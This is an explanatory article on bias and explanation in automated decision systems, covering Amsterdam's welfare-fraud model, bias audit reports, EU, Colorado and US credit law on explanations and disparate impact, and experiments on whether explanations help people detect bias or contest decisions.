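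The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants while finding a higher share of applications that it should reject. It chose a type of model that people can read, and left out gender, nationality and ethnic background. The training data came from past investigations, so the model learned from caseworkers' judgements, including any prejudiced ones. More than half of these cases had the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged about 7% of welfare recipients.

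The first version of the model gave these results:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures and better on the fourth. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others in these data merited investigation. With base rates that far apart, the measures were bound to conflict. The base rates also rest on caseworkers' judgements. The city chose to equalise the second measure, which spreads the burden of needless investigations evenly. This was reasonable, since investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes.

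Before putting the model into use, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

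The city then *reweighted* the training data. Among cases that had merited investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to the others, and it did the opposite among the remaining cases. In the retrained model, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost vanished. The city did not try to correct other differences, and the gap between full-time parents and everyone else grew.

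In the summer of 2023 the city let the retrained model screen all new applications. The model was biased again, but in the opposite direction. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The number of investigations rose, and the share that found a real problem barely changed. In late November the city shelved the project.

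Nobody has fully explained the reversal. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low. That would explain the extra investigations and would have been easy to fix, but it would not explain the change in who was wrongly flagged. The city also lost its best comparison, parallel decisions by caseworkers, because the model had replaced their screening during the pilot.

The journalists faced the same limits on access that Article 4a of the AI Act now imposes. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists designed tests for the city to run and had to trust the totals it returned for eight demographic groupings. The city could not exactly reproduce its earlier split of the data into training and test sets, and some of the new figures differed from its published bias report by more than rounding would explain, though the conclusions were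 the same.

Amsterdam's earlier test results were probably accurate for the applications they covered, but they did not predict what happened more than a year later. The city found the problem by measuring again in live use, and it acted on the result even though no pass mark required it to. But its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, still describes the system as treating groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry marks the system as out of use but does not mention the pilot's results.

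### What a usable report states

A reader of that entry would need to know which version of the model the city tested, on whom, and what it did next. The lender's report could answer such questions in a page:

| Item | The lender's entry | What a reader could miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| System version | The current formula with a threshold of 60, before loan officers overrule any refusals | That the lender has since retrained the model |
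| Population | Everyone who applied to this lender for a personal loan last year | That most of the data came from other lenders |
| Counts | Approved 360 of 600 locals and 160 of 400 immigrants; 100 more applicants of unknown birthplace, of whom it approved 50 | That a ratio rests on a dozen people |
| Measures | Approval rates 60% and 40%, impact ratio 0.67; precision 93.3% and 90%; true positive rates unknown | That the lender chose its most flattering measure |
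| Uncertainty | A gap of 14 to 26 points allowing for chance; a ratio of 0.56 to 0.84 allowing for unknown birthplaces | That the ratio could be on either side of 0.8 |
| Tester | An outside firm that the lender paid, with access to the formula and to totals by group | That the tester had a reason to be kind, or could not look for causes |
| Action | Years at an address beyond the second no longer count; new test in six months | That the lender found a gap and did nothing |

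Counts are the most valuable entry in a bias report because readers can use them to recalculate most of the others. In New York, Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the posted selection rate did not match the posted numbers of applicants and selections. They could detect the mismatch only because the reports included both the rate and the counts.

An auditor's independence is hard to establish in one line of a bias report. New York City bars auditors who helped to build or distribute the tool, work for the employer or vendor, or have a financial interest in either. But the city has no list of approved auditors, and the employer or vendor chooses the auditor. An auditor that meets every rule may still hope to be hired again next year, which gives it a motive to avoid reporting bad results. The report should therefore name the auditor and state who paid it and what it could examine.

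The report also must stay available. Gerchick and colleagues saw employers and auditors post a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the previous year's results. They recommend that employers send each audit to the enforcing agency for a public archive and keep earlier versions online. The lender's promise of a new test in six months is more useful if applicants can compare the two reports.

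## How laws separate the three duties

Whether the lender has to produce a report like that, tell applicants about the model, or explain a refusal depends on where it operates. Lawmakers treat these as separate duties and often adopt one without the others. New York City's hiring law, for instance, requires a notice and a bias audit but does not entitle rejected candidates to an explanation. Since 2025, the EU, Colorado and American credit regulators have done roughly the opposite, keeping or extending explanation requirements while postponing or dropping rules on bias.

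### A phone contract for €10 a month

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) deals with notice and explanation in different articles. Under Articles 13 and 14, an organisation must tell people that it makes automated decisions about them. Under Article 15, a person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether those words gave people a right to an explanation.

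The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, settled this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment.

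The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy exempted it from disclosing more. It had already given CK a score and told her that certain social and demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the agency had arrived at the score.

That ruling was final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, refused to do so. It considered that the agency had met its obligation, although the agency had told CK nothing new since the ruling. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what the agency owed her. The expert listed:

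- the personal data that the agency had used
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the agency had given CK on each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the agency to hand over a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check its explanation. She had good reason to check, because the information she had received said her credit standing was very good, yet the assessment that the phone company used had found her unable to afford €10 a month.

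### What the agency had to explain

The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this was required under EU law. The CJEU confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of how the automated process works and of the result in their own case. The organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. It can't avoid this duty by pointing to the complexity of its system.

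The words "actually applied" mean, in effect, that the explanation must be faithful. If the agency had given CK one result and the phone company another, it had to explain the difference.

Disclosing the algorithm would not have been enough, because the CJEU held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. The invented lender's formula has only three inputs, and an applicant can work through it with a calculator. The lender could reasonably include it in a letter, with a sentence about what it means. A list of a neural network's 941 weights would clearly not count as an explanation.

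The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could find it a sufficient explanation to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This seems to describe a counterfactual, such as "we would have approved you if you had lived at your address for seven years". The wording could also fit LIME's weights, since "each further year adds four points" tells the applicant how changes in the data affect the result. The CJEU did not say which changes an organisation should describe, or how many.

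The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to their data when this would reveal a business secret. An organisation that wants to withhold information for this reason must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

### Whether the judgment weakens challenges

The Vienna court had asked whether the information must let a person check its accuracy. Jean Richard de la Tour, the advocate general who advised the CJEU before it ruled, proposed a demanding test. AlgoSoc (2024), a Dutch research programme, wrote that under this test the person should be able to verify objectively that the method and criteria in the explanation lead to the result.

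The CJEU's answer contains no such test. The court pointed out that people can check their personal data under another part of Article 15, but that part shows them only the data, not what the organisation did with it. CK could therefore find a wrong date of birth, but might not be able to find a false statement about how the agency weighted her date of birth. With the expert's list, she or someone helping her could have repeated the calculation.

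This objection is serious because a plain sentence is easy to write and hard to disprove. The agency's claim of equal weighting was short and clear, but it did not fit the result. Even a true sentence can be selective. In Hinns and colleagues' example, the counterfactual that left out gender was clear, so the applicant could not have called it unintelligible.

AlgoSoc had expected that a test of objective verifiability might push organisations towards simpler models for important decisions, because it would be hard for complex ones to pass. Without the test, organisations have less reason to switch. They also have little guidance on how to describe "the procedure and principles". The law firm Covington, three of whose lawyers represented Dun & Bradstreet in the case, noted that the CJEU gave no further detail on this.

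One argument for the judgment is that most people could do very little with a scoring formula. De la Tour also thought that organisations need not disclose their algorithms, since people without technical training are unlikely to understand them. According to the CJEU, the explanation is meant to let people express their view and contest the decision, and they can do neither if they don't understand it. Data protection authorities can still verify an organisation's explanation, because the GDPR empowers them to obtain any information they need. With the model and the data, they can check it far better than a customer can.

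That defence depends on the authorities doing the checking. By October 2019, CK had an order from the data protection authority and a final court ruling, but more than five years later she was still waiting for a proper explanation. The judgment describes well what a customer should receive, but a customer who suspects the explanation is false will usually need an official to investigate.

### Scores that humans act on

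The right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. In December 2023, the CJEU ruled on what counts as such a decision in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The ruling largely prevents a credit agency from avoiding the right by arguing that it only supplies a number and that the bank makes the decision.

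If the invented lender bought its scores from an agency and refused nearly everyone who scored below 60, the agency's scoring would therefore probably count. This is less clear for a lender that calculates its own scores and has loan officers who often overrule them.

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive avoids this difficulty. Its rules apply from 20 November 2026, and Article 18(8) covers any assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer makes the final decision. The consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing. They can also express their own view and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. An applicant could use these rights to challenge a mistake in their address history or, if their file is accurate, to ask why the address matters.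 The article does not entitle anyone to learn how the lender's approvals differ between groups.

### The AI Act's dates

The AI Act has its own rules on explanation and bias, and they no longer start together. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amendment that added Article 4a, moved most duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The EU rules that matter most to a refused loan applicant now have these dates:

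| Duty | Law | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people about automated decisions | GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | May 2018 |
| Explain a solely automated decision on request | GDPR, Article 15 | May 2018 |
| Explain a credit assessment that involves automated processing | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | 20 November 2026 |
| Explain a decision based on a high-risk AI system | AI Act, Article 86 | 2 August 2026 on paper, but its force before December 2027 is uncertain |
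| Examine a high-risk system's data for bias | AI Act, Article 10 | 2 December 2027 |

Article 86 of the EU AI Act, as Covington quotes it, entitles people to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies to decisions that significantly affect someone, and only where other EU law does not already provide it. It may therefore be most useful outside lending. For example, if a recruiter rejects a job applicant after looking at a score, the applicant might have no claim under the GDPR, because a human made the decision, and the Consumer Credit Directive does not cover jobs.

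It is unclear whether that job applicant can use Article 86 yet. The article is outside the chapter that the EU postponed, so read literally, it has applied since 2 August 2026. The systems it refers to are also already listed in an annex to the Act. But the postponed chapter contains the rules that determine which listed systems are high-risk. An employer could argue that no system is legally high-risk until those rules apply, so nobody yet has a right that depends on that classification. Both readings are defensible, and until a court chooses between them, a refused loan applicant is safer relying on the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive.

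The date for the bias duty is much clearer. From 2 December 2027, Article 10 will require providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. The article does not specify a bias metric or a maximum gap, and it does not require providers to send their findings to the people their systems score.

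The European standards bodies are drafting a technical standard on managing bias in AI systems, prEN 18283, which is supposed to supply some of the detail. Under the AI Act, a provider that follows a finished standard can be presumed to comply with the duties it covers, once the European Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The choice of measures in such a standard matters a great deal, because the invented lender looks even-handed when judged on precision but badly biased when judged on true positive rates.

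EU law already forbids ethnic discrimination in services such as lending, including indirect discrimination through a neutral rule. The delay to the AI Act does not change that, but it means providers can go another year without a specific duty under the Act to look for the kind of evidence an immigrant applicant would need to prove such discrimination. Article 4a allows deployers to look for this evidence but does not require them to.

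### Colorado's two acts

In 2024 Colorado passed a law that covered all three duties. Organisations that used high-risk AI systems, called deployers, had to tell people when a system would help to decide about their jobs, loans, housing and similar matters, and give them the main reasons if the decision went against them. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme and carry out regular impact assessments that analysed the risk of *algorithmic discrimination*, which covered unlawful differences in treatment or impact. Both developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from that discrimination.

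The act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026 but never did. Businesses objected to how broad its risk management and impact assessment requirements were, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*. President Trump's Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, cited the act as an example of excessive regulation. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued. The National Law Review reports that xAI and Colorado's attorney general then jointly asked the court to suspend enforcement, and the court agreed on 27 April 2026.

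Colorado's legislature replaced the act within weeks. It passed Senate Bill 26-189 on 12 May, and the governor signed the bill two days later, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Scace (2026) explains in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that the old act required users of AI to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, while the new one focuses mainly on notice and related rights.

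| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before the decision | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation of an adverse outcome | Principal reasons, and how the AI system contributed | A plain-language description of the technology's role, with details left to state rules |
| Correction of wrong data and human review | Yes | Yes |
| Impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Duty of care against algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
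| In force | Never | Due 1 January 2027 |

The new act applies to technology that an organisation uses to "materially influence" an important decision, and DLA Piper (2026) lists lending among the decisions it covers. The lender could not avoid the act by arguing that its loan officers have the final word, as it might under the federal inventory's "principal basis" definition. The act's definition of an adverse outcome includes decisions that materially reduce or restrict someone's access, as well as outright refusals (Colorado General Assembly, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*). Colorado might therefore require an explanation for some decisions like the low credit limits in the Apple Card affair, for which the lender owed customers no reasons.

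It is less certain how much that explanation will contain. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, an earlier version of the bill gave deployers 30 days after an adverse outcome to provide a plain-language description of the technology's role. "Our model calculated a score, and we refuse applicants below 60" would describe that role accurately but would not explain why this applicant scored 36. It would be more like a purpose statement sent after the decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* notes that the act requires the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January 2027 that clarify these disclosures, so the attorney general can ask for more.

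Consumers can also ask for the personal data that the technology used, have factual errors corrected and request a meaningful human review. These rights could get the refused applicant a loan if the lender had recorded the wrong date for the move. They would help recent immigrants much less if their files are correct. The new act does not require the lender to find out that it approves immigrants two-thirds as often as others, and a human reviewer who sees one accurate file at a time is unlikely to notice.

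Other laws still prohibit discrimination after the repeal of the duty of care, and Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, notes that the new act has a section on the civil liability of developers and deployers. But someone other than the deployer now has to find the discrimination first. The impact assessments would have put some of the evidence in the deployer's files, where the attorney general might have found it.

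Enforcement of the notice and explanation duties may also be lenient at first. Only the attorney general can enforce them, and people who receive no explanation cannot sue under the act. Until 2030, the attorney general must give an organisation 60 days to correct a fixable violation, unless it was knowing or repeated.

The National Law Review considers many of the claims in xAI's lawsuit moot because the new act removed the algorithmic discrimination obligations at the centre of the dispute. The act kept the duties that had drawn less opposition.

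### Reasons for refusals in American credit law

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since long before they used machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned discrimination by sex or marital status, and Congress added race, religion, national origin and other characteristics in 1976. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now writes the detailed rules, known as Regulation B.

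Regulation B, a federal rule, requires lenders to explain why they refused an application but not to give notice that they used AI. A lender must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, and it is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The invented lender would have to name the short time at the address or the missed payment.

From 1977, Regulation B also dealt with unintended discrimination by recognising an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. Under the official commentary, quoted in the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a practice with a disparate impact could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less harmful means. The regulation did not require lenders to publish bias tests, but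 it gave them a strong reason to run some in private.

On 21 July 2026 a new rule removed the effects test. Regulation B now states that the Act does not provide for one. A neutral input that acts as a proxy is unlawful only if the lender designed or applied it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on a protected characteristic. The duty to give reasons for refusals did not change.

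In the case of the invented lender, immigrants could have argued under the old rule that counting years at an address beyond the second widened the gap in approvals without improving predictions of repayment. The lender's motives would have been irrelevant. The new rule would require them to show that the lender meant to disadvantage them. An analyst who kept the input because it predicted repayment, and never thought about immigrants, would have done nothing unlawful. The refusal letter would still correctly give "length of residence" as the reason.

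The CFPB had changed its practice before the rule took effect. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the agency told Congress in its spring 2026 report that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Models rarely leave such evidence, because a program that learns to give weight to an address has no motive. A lender's emails might still show why an analyst chose an input.

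### The argument over the effects test

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which announced the rule, bases it mainly on the wording of the 1974 Act. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a discrimination law covers disparate impact if its wording refers to the results of people's actions as well as their state of mind, and if this reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act has such wording, since it forbids a seller or landlord to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The 1974 Act only forbids a lender to "discriminate" against an applicant "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The CFPB concludes that these words concern how a lender treats people, not the effects of its policies.

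The regulators who adopted the effects test in 1977 relied on congressional committee reports. A 1976 Senate report stated that courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB accepts that the reports support the old rule but argues that they cannot add to the text Congress enacted.

It also argues, on practical grounds, that fear of liability might lead lenders to consider protected characteristics when they design their policies, which the law is supposed to prevent. At the invented lender, for example, an analyst might check immigrants' approval rates before deciding how many years at an address to count. America's Credit Unions' *Final Regulation B rule will provide clarity and protect consumers* adds that removing the test will reduce uncertainty and avoid discouraging innovative, inclusive credit programmes.

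The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, and most opposed it. Critics read the credit law's phrase "on the basis of" differently from the CFPB. They note that the Supreme Court used the same phrase in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact, three years before Congress passed the credit law. They also point to the law's section on punitive damages, which has courts consider how far a lender's violation was intentional, and this would be odd if every violation had to be intentional. The CFPB replies that intent comes in degrees, and that even reckless disregard for the law is a form of intent.

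The most awkward precedent for the CFPB concerns another part of the Fair Housing Act, section 805(a), which covers home loans. Much like the credit law, it forbids businesses to "discriminate" because of race and doesn't mention effects, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB answers that a neighbouring provision exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race, which would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were unlawful. The credit law has no comparable exemption. But the CFPB concedes in a footnote that Congress added the appraisers' exemption well after it passed section 805, which makes it weaker evidence of what the original words meant.

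Earlier court decisions favour the critics, but less than the critics suggest. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that the credit law covers disparate impact, and two more have assumed it without deciding. The CFPB objects that the first two barely discussed the law's text. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. Under its 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges must interpret a statute for themselves instead of deferring to an agency, so the new rule cannot settle it either.

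Many opponents argued that disparate impact is especially important for AI-driven credit models because intentional discrimination is hard to prove. The CFPB generally replied to such arguments that policy cannot override the law. One industry commenter argued that lenders already have every incentive to find and lend to creditworthy people. Lenders do have that incentive, but a lender that never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid can repeat the same mistake for years.

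### Lawsuits and state laws

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, Rise Economy, BLDS and SolasAI filed the first in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. BLDS and SolasAI help lenders test for discrimination, so they have a commercial interest as well as a legal one. The plaintiffs argue that the rule contradicts the statute, that the CFPB allowed only 32 days for comments, that it analysed the costs and benefits inadequately, and that it had no validly appointed director. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case is pending.

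The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second suit on 29 October in Massachusetts. According to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), the suit also challenges the rule's narrowing of the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. Before the change, the ban stopped lenders from avoiding Black communities when they chose where to open branches or advertise. The change also matters for bias tests, because approval rates cover only people who apply. The NCLC, one of the rule's sharpest critics, represents the plaintiffs.

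Even if both lawsuits fail, the federal Fair Housing Act will still cover disparate impact in mortgages and other home-related loans. In January 2026 the housing department proposed repealing its disparate impact regulation, but the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling interprets the statute and does not depend on that regulation. The Act generally would not cover the invented lender's ordinary personal loans.

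State law fills part of the gap. According to the NCLC, every state except Mississippi has credit discrimination statutes, and those in California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York are particularly strong. Not all of these statutes cover disparate impact. New York's Department of Financial Services, which investigated Apple Card, has written to remind lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful under state law. In May 2026, Maryland added protection against policies with discriminatory effects to its housing law.

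These laws are one reason many large lenders will probably keep testing their models. Several industry commenters who supported the federal rule asked the CFPB to confirm that they could still estimate applicants' group membership for these tests, because other laws would continue to hold them liable for unequal effects. An anonymous commenter predicted that the rule would hardly change how banks organise their compliance work. A small lender that operates in a single state with a weak law has less reason to keep testing.

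Federal law would require the invented lender to give refused applicants in New York and Mississippi the same reasons. In New York, an applicant could start a case under state law with the 20-point gap in approvals. In Mississippi, an applicant who wanted to challenge the gap without proving intent would first have to persuade a federal court that the CFPB has misread the 1974 Act.

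## Whether explanations help people find bias and challenge decisions

The refusal letters that applicants in New York and Mississippi would receive are useful only if people can act on them. Supporters often promise that explanations will expose biased models and let people challenge decisions.

An explanation might expose bias if the reason it gives is obviously discriminatory, such as "born abroad", or is a proxy that is nearly as obvious. But if the reason is a short time at an address, the recipient can't tell from one letter whether it affects some groups more than others, because that pattern shows up only across many cases.

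In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (2023), Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues reviewed what researchers say about methods such as LIME and SHAP and identified seven typical claims about how they relate to fairness. In a shorter version, *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of XAI* (2023), they ask researchers to be more specific about which method helps whom with which fairness goal. Experiments can answer that question for ordinary people looking at one decision at a time.

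### What people notice

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked 350 people to predict which applicants for small loans would repay on time. Each participant saw ten applicants and a model's predictions before making their own. The model favoured three of the five men and two of the five women, a ratio of 0.67, the same as the invented lender's. The model used gender directly for some participants. For others it used the applicant's university, and women's colleges served as a proxy for gender. Some participants also saw a chart of how far each input had pushed the prediction.

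When the model used gender, people who saw the charts were significantly more likely to recognise that it was unfair. When it used the university, the charts made no significant difference. In both cases, people with charts accepted fewer women than people without them, so their decisions became less equal even when they had noticed the bias. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts may have helped people rationalise the model's predictions. The charts also made people more accurate, but the researchers had built the data so that women repaid late more often, so anyone who followed the bias would score well.

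After the first ten applicants, the researchers told participants that the model had failed the four-fifths rule, and told some of them which universities were associated with women. Without charts, participants who received both facts about the university model were more likely to call it unfair, but their decisions did not become significantly more equal. With charts, these disclosures improved both participants' judgement of the university model and the equality of their decisions, so explaining a single case helped once people also had the result of a bias test.

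More explanation can also make people less critical. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, showed 83 people a model that predicted who would pass the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. The model was right 93.7% of the time because most people pass, but predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time.

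Each participant saw the model's predictions while judging eight candidates. One group saw little else besides the candidates' profiles, and a second also saw figures on the model's accuracy. A third group saw those figures, charts comparing each candidate with others, and profiles of similar past candidates. These profiles showed the past candidates' real exam results instead of the model's predictions for them, which helped to hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

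Participants with the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other participants. They also trusted it more than the group with the least information did. In the least-informed group, 12 of 28 people raised a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in the other two groups. Nobody in any group fully worked out the model's rule.

The study was small, and ratings of the model's gender bias and overall bias did not differ significantly between groups. The researchers deliberately left out feature attributions, which would have pointed to race, so the experiment does not show that LIME or SHAP would have failed. But a lender that chooses what goes into its letters could pad them with the same kind of accurate information.

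In the newest experiment, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 Americans granted or denied parole to invented candidates. They did this without help, with an AI recommendation, and with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias, in an order that varied between participants. The researchers measured how much each person's accuracy differed between Black and white candidates. The gap was smallest with the chart, and they concluded that such charts make decisions fairer.

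However, participants made more decisions in some conditions than in others, and small samples produce large gaps by luck. Suppose a participant has no racial bias and is right 60% of the time about everyone, which is close to the accuracy in all three conditions. Chance alone would then produce these average gaps:

| Condition | Decisions per person | Measured gap (points) | Gap expected from chance (points) |
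|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 26.6 | 27 |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 16.7 | 19 |
| Recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 | 14 |

Daish and colleagues report a simulation in which the different numbers of decisions had no significant effect, but the table suggests that these differences could account for the whole improvement. The experiment also could not test whether people detect an unfair model, because a random number generator, rather than a real model, produced the bias charts.

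### Explanations that fit some groups worse

A post-hoc explanation can be less accurate for one group than for another, a problem that *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) investigates. Suppose the lender adopted a complicated model and explained its decisions with a simpler one. If the simple model matched the complicated one for 570 of the 600 locals and 320 of the 400 immigrants, it would match 89% of decisions overall, but it would differ for 5% of locals and 20% of immigrants. Immigrants would be four times as likely as locals to receive reasons from a model that would have decided their case differently.

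*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* cites a 2020 study that found systematically lower explanation quality for demographic minorities. The survey also proposes a general test. Let E be the explanation, A the protected group and X the facts that are relevant to the decision. Explanations are fair if, for every x and any two groups a and b,

P(E | X = x, A = a) = P(E | X = x, A = b)

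Under this test, people who are alike in every relevant respect should receive the same mix of explanations, whatever their group. The test can catch unfairness that a comparison of outcomes misses. In the survey's example, a model approves two applicants who differ only in their group, but it penalises one more for debt and rewards the other more for income.

Whether the invented lender passes depends on what counts as relevant. If income, missed payments and years at the address all count, it passes, because applicants with the same three inputs get the same explanation. If years at the address beyond the second are irrelevant to repayment, it probably fails, because immigrants and locals who were otherwise alike would still tend to get different values for the address. Somebody has to decide what is relevant before running the test, because the test can't determine that.

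The survey describes a six-step audit that starts with automated measures and ends by checking whether people can interpret the explanations. It also argues that fairness requires every group to be equally able to understand and act on the explanations it receives, and says that no existing measure covers this. For example, a letter from the lender in legal English could be accurate but less useful to someone who moved to the country last year.

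### Changing yourself or the decision

People seek *recourse* when they accept a decision and change their circumstances to get a different one, as the refused applicant would by waiting six years and reapplying. They *contest* a decision when they argue that it was wrong, as the applicant would by proving that they had already lived at the address for seven years.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that research on explanations has concentrated on recourse and neglected contesting decisions. They suggest this is partly because organisations have little incentive to give people evidence to use against them. They also prove that common explanations provide very little basis for challenging a decision, even when an explanation conflicts with common sense.

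In an example from Freiesleben and colleagues, a model trained on the German Credit data refused someone who asked for a loan of 1,344. The closest counterfactual, meaning the smallest change that would have led to approval, was to ask for 1,382. Asking for slightly more money should not make anyone a better risk, so the model has probably made a mistake. But the mistake could be approving the larger loan, in which case the refusal was right. Freiesleben and colleagues show that the explanation methods LIME and anchors have the same weakness. When an explanation from either method conflicts with a sound intuition, it shows that the model is wrong about someone similar. This is true of most models and does not justify reversing the decision being explained.

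They propose three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender by its own standards:

- *Incorrect inputs.* The applicant proves that a record is wrong and that the right one would change the result.
- *Overruling evidence.* The applicant points to something that the model never considered, such as years of loan repayments in another country.
- *Predictive multiplicity.* Equally good models disagree about the applicant.

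To prove that an input is wrong, an applicant needs to see their file and try corrected values in the model. Evidence for overruling a decision, such as foreign repayments, is harder to use because the lender has no formula for scoring it, so the applicant has to persuade a person that it matters.

Predictive multiplicity comes from arbitrary choices in training, such as the random numbers that a learning program starts from. Suppose the lender trained ten models in the same way, with equally good results, and seven refused the applicant while three approved. If the right answer is to approve, seven of the ten are wrong. If it is to refuse, three are wrong. So, whatever the right answer is,

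share of models that are wrong ≥ the smaller of the two shares = 30%

This figure shows that the outcome depended partly on luck, so an applicant could reasonably ask a person to look again. It does not mean there is a 30% chance that the refusal was wrong, because if refusal was the right answer, the three models that approved the application were wrong.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people in the EU may already have a right to this evidence, because Article 22 of the GDPR lets them contest solely automated decisions and express their point of view. The CJEU did not recognise such a right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The researchers also assume that the lender wants to approve everyone who would repay and will change its mind when it sees good evidence. They acknowledge that many real disputes are more hostile, and they leave open who would supply the evidence and who would mediate.

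### Enough to ask for a review

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are more hopeful about counterfactuals, partly because they require only evidence strong enough to trigger a review of a decision, rather than to overturn it. By that standard, the strange advice to borrow 38 more might be worth showing to a loan officer, although it proves nothing about the refusal.

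Their strongest example is a counterfactual about a trait that should not affect the decision: "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview." A job applicant can use this to challenge the decision even if a smaller change, such as one more year of experience, would also have led to an interview. It would not help the applicant get a different result next time, because applicants can't change their race. An employer that tells candidates only the smallest change they could make will therefore tend to leave out the counterfactuals that matter most for a challenge.

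Supplying all of these counterfactuals would be a lot of work, because characteristics can matter in combination. Someone might have got the same result if she were white or if she were a man, but a different result if she were a white man. With five yes-or-no characteristics, there are 31 combinations to check. People also need background knowledge to use many counterfactuals. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, whom employers rejected for low-skill service jobs because of a personality test. Learning that a better test result would have got him an interview was not enough for a complaint. He also had to connect his result to his bipolar disorder and show that the disorder was irrelevant to the work.

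They consider counterfactuals an inefficient tool for finding simple errors. A bank that has miscalculated a customer's debts could send dozens of true counterfactuals without revealing the mistake, whereas showing the customer their file would probably reveal it at once.

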